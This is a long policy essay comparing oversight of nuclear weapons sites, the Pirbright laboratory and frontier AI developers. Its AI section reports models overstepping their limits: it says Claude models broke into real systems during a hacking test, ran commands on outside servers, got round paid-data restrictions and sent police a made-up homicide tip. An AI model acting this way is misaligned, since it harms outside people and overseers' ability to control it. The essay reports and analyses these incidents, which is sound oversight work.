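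The NNSA's safety chief, James McConnell, also told the Center that the number of working days lost to accidents had held steady and was lower than in comparable industries. His chart compared six years of NNSA figures with the industry rate for a single year, repeated for all six, which hid the steady improvement in those industries. The Center's own claim that accidents had become more frequent is not much stronger, because it relied partly on the number of enforcement notices, which rose from five in 2013 to 16 in 2015. As McConnell pointed out, notices often come years after the accidents, and a more active enforcement office would also issue more of them.

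In an internal paper from 2010, a Sandia official dismissed the idea that contractors work harder when their fee is at risk, writing that "we just don't operate that way". Sandia's managers were trying to negotiate a larger fixed fee at the time, so the remark served their interests, though the high marks in the table give it some support. Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general for 17 years, thought the real threat was losing the contract. The department seldom took a contract away, and the average contract lasted 17 years with extensions.

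### The prosecution over Rocky Flats

Criminal charges are a heavier threat, but the government has rarely brought them against a weapons contractor. Rockwell International made plutonium pits under contract at Rocky Flats, a plant the government owned. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of crime.

In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, including storing hazardous waste illegally and polluting water. It paid $18.5 million, then a record for hazardous waste offences. No individual faced charges. Members of the grand jury, which had heard evidence for more than two years, wanted to indict both Rockwell employees and Energy Department officials, but the prosecutors refused and settled with the company. The judge kept the jurors' report secret, except for an edited version released in 1993.

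At Rocky Flats, public ownership weakened the prosecution of a private company, because the department had known about many of the practices and had put weapons production first. A jury might have hesitated to convict a manager for doing what the customer wanted. A House subcommittee led by Howard Wolpe criticised the prosecutors' reasoning because it meant that the department's tolerance of illegal conduct protected everyone involved.

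Government officials can be prosecuted personally. In 1989 a federal jury convicted three civilian managers of hazardous waste crimes at an Army chemical weapons laboratory in Maryland, and they received probation. The Army ran that laboratory itself, so the managers could not share the blame with a contractor.

Rocky Flats also shows how the indemnity works. Landowners near the plant sued in 1990, claiming that its plutonium had reduced their property values. The case ended in 2016 with the $375 million settlement, which also covered Dow Chemical, the plant's earlier operator. Under the indemnity, taxpayers paid the settlement, which was about twenty times as large as Rockwell's fine. The landowners waited 26 years for their money, although the Department of Energy describes the system as prompt.

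### When a government fines a government

Direct public operation may make it simpler to assign blame than using a contractor, but it means the regulator has to punish another public body. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, examines this situation.

They expected public bodies to break the rules more often, for two reasons. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, while the manager of a city-owned one has to persuade elected politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere. A public manager also has less to fear from enforcement, because fines come out of public funds rather than owners' profits and the regulator cannot easily close a town's only waterworks. The manager may find it easier to ask political allies for leniency than to comply.

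The researchers tested this on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, using records from 2000 to 2011, and on about 4,200 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act, using records from 2010 to 2013. Both laws apply to public and private facilities alike. The main differences were:

| Public facilities compared with private ones | Difference |
|---|---|
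| Air: likelihood of breaking the law | 9% higher |
| Air: likelihood of a high-priority violation | 20% higher |
| Water: number of health violations | 14% higher |
| Water: likelihood of a monitoring violation | 29% higher |
| Air: likelihood of a fine after a violation | 20% lower |
| Water: likelihood of formal enforcement after a violation | 3% lower |

The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them leniently. The gap in fines under the air law is substantial, but the gap in formal enforcement under the water law is small. The apparent leniency could also be justified if the public violations were less serious in ways that the records did not capture.

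Ownership was not assigned at random. Cities often run the older water systems, or those that no company wants to buy, and statistical adjustments can only allow for recorded differences. The figures also count only the violations that regulators discovered, so they would be misleading if regulators inspected one group more closely. The laws in the study mostly concern routine pollution, which inspectors can measure, rather than rare laboratory disasters.

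Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a state-run laboratory would obey its regulator more readily than a company would. If a British court fined AWE today, the money would come from a company that the Ministry of Defence owns.

### The drain at Pirbright

Public and private incentives both failed to prevent leaks from the drains at Pirbright, the probable source of the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the private company Merial each treated their waste with acid before releasing it into the drains, and the institute's plant at the far end treated it again with caustic soda. Any live virus that survived the acid could therefore escape through leaks before it reached the plant. Inspectors found cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes along the route, and the month before the outbreak had been unusually wet.

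Both organisations benefited from the pipes, and each would have gained if the other had paid for new ones. But the dispute over sharing the bill was probably only part of the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that new pipes cost £3 million and would remove a 5% chance of an escape that costs farmers £100 million. The repair would prevent an average of £5 million in losses, so it is worth doing. But if an escape would cost the institute and Merial only £10 million each, the repair is worth £500,000 to each of them, or £1 million together. Even a single company that owned the whole site, facing both losses, would have left the old pipes in the ground. The same can happen when most of the damage falls on people who cannot make the operator pay.

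Most of those who lost money when foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in 2007 could not recover it in court, because English law had already settled the question. After an earlier outbreak nearby, local auctioneers sued because the authorities had closed the cattle markets. In 1965 the High Court assumed that the virus had come from the laboratory, but ruled that the laboratory owed a duty only to people whose animals or property were at risk of infection, and not to businesses that merely lost trade. Farmers whose animals had stayed healthy lost their claim under the same rule in 2009. The government compensated farmers whose herds it had to slaughter, so taxpayers carried part of the loss, and no one was prosecuted.

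By Hart and colleagues' reasoning, more government control should have helped, because a government is supposed to take harm to farmers into account. But the government already funded the institute, licensed the site and would have to compensate farmers after an outbreak, so it had better reasons than either occupant to replace the pipes. The money for new pipes would have come out of a known budget in a particular year, whereas nobody had to budget for an outbreak that might never happen.

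## Inspectors and the information they are refused

The Energy Department both pays for the work at America's nuclear weapons sites and inspects it, as the funder does at Pirbright. In 1988 Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), to examine hazards at these sites and advise the energy secretary. The board depends on the department for much of its information, and in 2026 the department began denying it access to meetings, reports and databases that had been open to its staff for years.

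### From the workshop floor to the public

Early in 2026 an employee at Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina asked for access to a glass workshop under renovation. A shift manager and a fire engineer went to look and found that several missing ceiling tiles had disabled the fire-suppression system. Nobody had started the laboratory's procedure for such faults. The DNFSB's inspectors described the incident in their *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026), which people outside the site could read. According to *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), by the campaign group SRS Watch, a fire at the same laboratory released radioactive material on 28 October. The fire may have been unrelated to the workshop.

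Most concerns start with a worker telling a supervisor. The contractor that operates the laboratory then decides whether the matter is serious enough to report, knowing that it could lose part of its fee. Its reports go to an NNSA field office, whose federal staff monitor the contractor on site.

In late May 2026 the field office at Los Alamos had about 75% of its planned staff, according to the DNFSB's inspectors there. Its managers expected to lose several more people within months, many of whom oversaw the contractor's safety. The true shortage was probably worse, because the staffing plan did not allow for the laboratory's faster pace of work. The office was choosing what to check partly by risk, which is sensible but gives little priority to hazards that nobody has noticed.

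Federal oversight can also shrink during a government shutdown, when contractors can keep working but only "excepted" federal staff report for duty. After the shutdown in the 2026 financial year, the DNFSB (2026) advised the department to make sure that those staff supervise safety adequately in future shutdowns.

Workers' allegations can also reach the board. At Pantex, the Texas plant where a contractor assembles and dismantles warheads, workers alleged problems with the quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during that work. The board investigated, and in October 2025 it sent the department 19 ways to improve and asked for a response by 15 April 2026. The department's headquarters missed the date without explanation, according to a letter that the DNFSB (2026) sent the energy secretary that month. It had still not responded in July.

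### Why Congress created the board

For more than forty years the government ran the weapons sites with little outside scrutiny. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Energy Department, set the safety rules and judged whether the sites followed them. During the Cold War the government shielded the sites from independent oversight to make as many weapons as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In the 1980s journalists reported that soil, air and water were contaminated and that workers had been exposed to radioactive materials. According to AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, Congress investigated and created the board.

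Congress did not create an outside regulator for the Department of Energy's defence sites. The department still regulates nuclear and worker safety there itself, as the DNFSB (2025) acknowledged in a letter to the energy secretary. Congress gave the uranium enrichment plants an outside regulator with legally binding powers when it prepared them for sale, but the weapons laboratories have never had one.

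The board can station resident inspectors at the sites and publish their weekly reports. It can also investigate, and it can ask the department for a report or briefing by a certain date, which is called a "reporting requirement". Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the energy secretary must respond to publicly but may reject.

The department used that freedom to reject a 2019 recommendation about the Savannah River buildings that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The board then asked for a yearly report on safety improvements there. The department accepted a 2020 recommendation and promised a clearer nuclear safety order by December 2024, but in May 2025 it said it could not estimate when the order would be ready. The board was still waiting in July 2026.

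ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reports that in 2012 the board recommended cleaning up a contaminated building at Savannah River, because a fire there could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times the yearly limit. The problem remained six years later.

The board is also small, with about 130 employees and $42 million in funding for the 2026 financial year, roughly 0.2% of what the NNSA spends on its nine main operating contracts.

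### What a licence adds

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, licenses AWE's sites, can order AWE to fix breaches and has prosecuted AWE. In the United States, the Department of Energy brings enforcement cases itself, as its NNSA did in August 2026 after a worker lost a thumb at Savannah River. The department does not issue violation notices to its own officials.

Licensing also makes missing information the operator's problem rather than the regulator's. When AWE's review of its uranium building didn't give ONR enough information to judge whether the building was safe, AWE had to write a new safety case.

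The board had the opposite experience at PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists run experiments with nuclear material that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA leaders were considering exempting it from rules on fire suppression and protecting people underground, although the agency's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss this. According to the DNFSB's *Report to Congress* (January 2026), NNSA leaders conditionally approved the exemption while the staff were waiting, and the project went ahead although the board lacked the information.

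ONR's advantage depends partly on AWE being a separate company that can hold licences and be prosecuted. A warhead site run directly by civil servants might be harder to hold to account, given the limits on prosecuting the Crown.

### The 2018 order and the 2022 agreement

For most of the board's history, the department and its contractors gave the board's staff what they asked for. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which denied the board access to draft documents and internal meetings and let the department decide which facilities the board could examine. Crosscut's *Trump limits access of board overseeing safety at Hanford site* (2019) reports that the order also barred federal and contractor employees from speaking to the board's staff without permission. This removed the only way for a worker's concern to reach the board without going through management.

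The board's technical staff read the order as also removing the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where the Los Alamos drum had burst, from the board's oversight. An NNSA official said the board would keep some access to the less hazardous facilities that the order excluded.

At a public hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had struggled to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and about its plutonium building, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety. The department said the order "ensures DOE does not abrogate its safety responsibilities to the DNFSB", according to Scientific American. One of the board's own leaders, Bruce Hamilton, was also proposing to cut its staff. New Mexico's two senators asked their colleagues to block both the order and the staff cuts.

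The order soon affected inspections. *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order* (Leone, 2019) reported that staff at one site had been refused entry to meetings with department officials twice in a row. Joyce Connery, a board member, called it a "140 roadblock".

Congress sided with the board in the defence authorisation act for the 2020 financial year. By the board's account, the act lets the secretary refuse access to a member of the board's staff only if that person lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. It also confirmed that the board may see internal deliberations as long as it does not publish them. GAO later found that the department had wrongly claimed the right to decide what access the board should have.

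The department refused no access requests in 2021, according to the Weapons Complex Monitor. The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs (2026) dates "significant access challenges" to that year, but it probably meant the earlier dispute, since Congress told the two bodies in 2021 to put their working arrangements in writing. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplementary agreement that June, which covered matters such as access to site databases and safety meetings.

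### A board with one member

The board is meant to have five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and needs three for a quorum. Seats have stayed empty under presidents of both parties. The board lost its quorum in October 2023, according to the DNFSB's *Press Releases*, and regained it for about five months after Patricia Lee joined in September 2024. The board lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when Connery, by then the chair, retired. Thomas Summers, the acting chair, left when his term ended on 18 October 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Lee has been the only member since, and her term ends in October 2027.

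A single member cannot issue a formal recommendation, so the board can no longer force the secretary to answer publicly. Inspectors still work at the sites. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to set reporting requirements. In January 2026 the board reached a year without a quorum. GAO had warned that after that point it "would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice", according to The Seattle Times.

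Some career officials at the department argued that they did not have to answer certain requests because the board had no quorum. Lee replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has, a point that the DNFSB (2025) had also stressed when Summers left. The access rules that Lee cited do not mention a quorum. But a secretary who ignores a reporting requirement now knows that the board will not respond with a formal recommendation.

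The White House asked Congress for $45 million for the board for 2027, slightly more than the year before, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. But the White House had still not nominated enough people for a quorum by November 2026, when the Arms Control Association held a briefing on the subject.

### The refusals of 2026

In its January 2026 report to Congress, the board said the department had not formally denied it anything, although some answers were months late. Within weeks, the NNSA withdrew the board's access to a regular safety call with its sites and to reports from its Nevada field office.

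On 10 March two senior officials sent a memo telling field office managers not to provide information if they thought a request might fall outside the board's legal authority, and to refer the request to headquarters. One of the officials was James McConnell, who had defended the NNSA's accident figures in 2017. By April the Nevada office was refusing requests based on the memo, according to the DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026).

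The day after the memo's date, the NNSA paused its help with a safety review at Pantex. The review concerned electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. The board's staff had already held two meetings about the testers and requested 33 documents. The NNSA said it was considering whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject, and by July it had not answered.

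On 10 July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". It listed eight requests that the department had explicitly refused:

| What the board's staff asked for | The NNSA's response | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| To listen to the regular safety call between the NNSA and its sites | Refused, but sent the slides | The call was for NNSA staff and contractors |
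| Nevada field office reports, and a schedule of safety documents (two requests) | Sent copies with parts blacked out | Some passages did not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| Weekly report from the field office at Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee | Refused | The report contained internal deliberations |
| To observe planning meetings on buildings and equipment | Refused, after about ten years of allowing it | The meetings came before decisions and mostly concerned other facilities |
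| Expert reviews behind two permanent safety exemptions at Pantex | Refused | The reviews were for internal use |
| Meetings and schedules for the Nevada plutonium experiments (two requests) | Refused | The schedule went beyond the board's mission; for the meetings, only an "internal review" |

The board also counted long-overdue answers as refusals. It was still waiting for draft changes to the department's radiation-protection rule and for a finished study of how the department makes plutonium pits. This second list slightly overstates the problem, since the board admits that later events had made two of its nine overdue staff requests moot. But the department had also failed to deliver a yearly report on criticality safety, the field in which a shortage of specialists helped to stop plutonium work at Los Alamos in 2013.

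Federal officials, rather than the companies that run the sites, made almost all the refusals on these lists. Sandia's operator had met the board's staff about the testers before the NNSA paused the review. Private operators hide things too, as ESMOR did at its New Jersey detention centre. But a government can order a contractor to produce a document and can threaten its fee or contract, while a department that refuses its own government's inspector faces no such threat. The board can write to the secretary, and it reports refusals to Congress twice a year, but it cannot fine anyone or close a building until the document arrives.

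The department also has a motive to withhold information. The officials responsible for safety at these sites are under orders to make plutonium pits faster, and a critical review from the board could slow production.

### The department's reasons

McConnell and Greg Sosson argued in the memo that the board is an advisory body and that the department must make every decision itself, as "owner and operator" of the sites. Contractors run most of the sites day to day, but the legal point is sound. Their argument resembles the department's defence of the 2018 order. If officials let an adviser direct their daily decisions, it is harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

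The two officials also wrote that the board may review only rules already in force, so the department should not share drafts. They said the President and the secretary need to deliberate in private, and pointed out that the board has no authority over buildings that are not defence nuclear facilities, or over the safety of the weapons themselves.

The argument about other buildings has some merit. Congress did limit the board to defence nuclear facilities, and the board agrees that it does not oversee weapon design. But the sentence in the law after the one excluding weapon safety gives the board any weapons information it needs for its own work, and the memo leaves this out. The law also entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, while the memo lets the department decide what is necessary.

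The argument about drafts is the weakest, because Congress had already rejected it. Advisers who see a safety rule only after it takes effect cannot help write it. The department is rewriting many of its safety rules, and in May 2026 it added expiry dates to several regulations.

Defenders of the department could add that the laboratories already complain of too many checks. But those complaints were mostly about approvals, and an inspector can listen to a call without having to approve anything.

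In May, the Department of Energy (2026) also sent Congress an annual report on its dealings with the board, but the report covers the financial year that ended in September 2025, before the board's staff began to notice a growing number of unanswered requests.

### When the weekly reports stopped

The last stage is publication, through which neighbours, journalists and Congress learn what inspectors have found. The trade magazine Nuclear News relied on a board report for its account of the glovebox fire at Los Alamos on 15 June 2026. At that point no one had publicly explained the cause.

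Before the board publishes anything, the department checks the draft for sensitive information. In July 2026 the board said the department had told it that it would stop checking for Controlled Unclassified Information, a broad category of material that is not secret but that the government restricts, and would check only for a narrower class of nuclear information. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, the board objected in a letter to the secretary on 24 July, arguing that the checks had protected the department's information throughout the board's history. Around the same time, the board stopped posting its weekly, monthly and technical reports while it worked with the department on the review process.

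The department could hold back the board's reports without banning them. Once it declined to check the drafts, the board had to choose between risking the release of sensitive information and publishing nothing. The board's own experts could review the drafts, but they would be judging the sensitivity of another agency's information, and that agency would complain if they got it wrong.

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board could not get full access to the Nevada site, and that the missing material included schedules of highly hazardous work. Senator Patty Murray of Washington state, home to the Hanford nuclear site, has called for "unobstructed safety oversight" by the board. The department is now refusing access under the law that Congress rewrote to end the previous dispute.

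## Who owns AI developers and what governments can see

Congress gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board a legal right to see what happens at nuclear weapons sites, though the Energy Department now refuses some of its requests. Congress has given no agency a similar right over frontier AI developers. Governments learn about these companies partly through recent laws in Europe and a few American states, and partly from what the companies choose to tell them.

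### Votes, profits and boards

Four American companies control the leading Western developers, and each divides power differently.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Who shares the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, selling shares to the public since November 2026 | A trust chooses most directors; the founders' single share decides the rest | Shareholders, including the founders, Amazon and Google |
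| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders have just over half the votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk has most of the votes | SpaceX's shareholders |

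Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most elaborate ownership arrangement. In November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering worth about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026). The new shareholders have almost no say in running it.

Control of Anthropic rests on two shares that carry no right to profits, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. If a majority of the founders can't agree, that share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the other shareholders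 on those matters.

The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their control. Amazon and Google hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. The two single shares work a little like the golden share that Britain kept in QinetiQ, but private individuals hold them and can use them to appoint directors as well as block decisions.

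The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Its members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so the trust should matter more later. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the trustees' careers support this view.

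OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit. When it restructured in October 2025, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the operating company and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, who supervises charities there and could have challenged the restructuring, obtained conditions under which a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model and the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions. None of the other three companies accepted conditions like these from a state official when it took its present form. The conditions still fall well short of a public charter, because Delaware cannot withdraw the company's right to exist for building a dangerous model.

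Google DeepMind has no separate board with power over its parent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure and that Google had turned them down. Ownership among the leading Chinese developers is more mixed. The founder of a hedge fund controls DeepSeek, the listed company Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and Zhipu took money from state investment funds before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, whoever owns them. The assessment deals mainly with what the chatbot may say.

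### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic and OpenAI are both registered in Delaware, where the directors of such a company must balance its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The company must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit.

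The law does not fix how much weight the benefit should get, and it requires no outside audit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not regulators or people harmed by a model. In a large listed company, shareholders need $2 million worth of shares to sue, which is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also vote to give up that status. xAI began as one in 2023, under Nevada law, and had dropped the status by May 2024. Few outsiders noticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

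Public benefit corporation status mostly protects directors who want to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

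The public benefit corporation has not been tested at the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI. Those listed on stock exchanges so far are much smaller firms, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". The law would then allow Anthropic's directors to accept lower profits but would not require them to.

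### The five powers again

At Pirbright, five powers were divided between two laboratories and a ministry. An AI developer holds two of them outright, because it owns its models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and its own staff run the work. It may rent its computers, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion. Its money comes from customers and investors, so no official can cut its fee after an annual review of its work.

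No American developer needs a licence to train a model, whereas Merial needed one to grow foot-and-mouth virus. Shareholders would bear the losses from an accident up to what the company is worth, and outsiders would bear the rest. Because developers have no indemnity like the one Congress gave to nuclear contractors, they have more reason to be careful, at least about harm that a court could trace to them.

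A private AI developer is in a position close to that of the private operator in Hart and colleagues' model, which keeps whatever it saves by taking less care. Competition also pushes developers to move faster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used its AI to build better AI. It was willing to have outside evaluators inside the company, but would accept other measures to slow development only if the whole industry did.

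### What companies must report and what they volunteer

Governments test models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US government's AI testing institute examine new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had similar access.

Direct testing lets officials see a model's behaviour for themselves. AISI, a government laboratory, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report in August 2026, so the public did not have to rely on the company's account. But AISI's own precautions were too weak,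 because it had deliberately left the internet connected, as was its usual practice at the time.

Companies also publish a good deal about their models. Anthropic issues a report with each release and, under its own policy, a broader risk report every three to six months. A company can usually rewrite such a policy when it becomes inconvenient.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, as well as cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The maximum fine is $1 million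 for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, by Mowshowitz's figure for its third-quarter revenue. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour reporting deadline, due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's rules are backed by stronger enforcement powers. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes a threshold of training computation, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual revenue. These powers are closer to ONR's than to the DNFSB's, but they apply to models offered in Europe and may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

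American securities law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose information about themselves. Anthropic's filing had to cover its voting structure, its finances and the main risks to its business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The law exists to protect investors, so the filing is a better guide to their financial risks than to the risks for everyone else. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger.

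### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident in July 2026 fell outside nearly all of these duties. Anthropic had asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it remembered "someone matching the description", although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

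Philadelphia police learned of Claude's false homicide tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, which was 81 days, "unacceptable".

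The public learned of the tip two days later, from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had also run commands on other organisations' servers and got round restrictions on data available only for a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It left the organisations unnamed at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

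The tip hurt nobody, so Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report it in California or Europe. Without the company's message, the police might never have known. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but its disclosure is also the only reason anyone can criticise it. A company that kept quiet about a similar event would look safer. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that the effects of the other incidents were "minimal".

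A reporting deadline alone would not have solved the problem, because the deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. Outside reviewers can help with discovery. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases of models breaking into real systems. The search missed the records of a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

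The October report led Anthropic to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The White House also directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has put far more pressure on Anthropic over its terms of sale than over any safety incident. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials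 to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept that wording, and the company refused.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The government could have bought from another company instead. Anthropic could have lost many private customers because of the ban on contractors, which gave the government strong leverage over a company in which it had no votes.

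The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier able to change the product. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, wrote that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which news reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said the episode raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working. An elected government can also fairly object to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out.

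Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. It argued that the department had skipped the legally required advance notice and was punishing the company for its views on AI safety. It also argued that the ruling against it would put other American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

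The government had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a broader 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

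Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law, which also covers sabotage and maliciously introduced functions, applied only to deceptive acts, not to a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

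Katsas's argument is close to the idea of an incomplete contract. No contract can specify how a model that does not yet exist will behave, so whoever trains it keeps the final say. A state that wanted that power would have to own a developer or set up its own laboratory, as some people propose. Excluding Anthropic gave officials neither that power nor a better view of its safety work.

In this case the government used its leverage to remove a supplier's restrictions on dangerous uses, so more state control would not necessarily mean more caution. Canada's government had similar priorities in 2008, when it dismissed the president of its nuclear regulator after a dispute over a reactor that hospitals needed.

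On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the designation remained in force.

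## Government shares, board seats and charters for AI companies

The Pentagon could forbid its contractors to do business with Anthropic, but it had no vote in the company and no seat on its board. In 2026 an American senator proposed giving the US government voting shares and board seats in every large AI company, OpenAI's chief executive suggested a much smaller stake, and Canada agreed to buy shares in a Canadian AI developer. The plans differ mainly in how much control comes with the shares. Few of them would give officials more information about hazards inside the companies.

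### The Sanders bill

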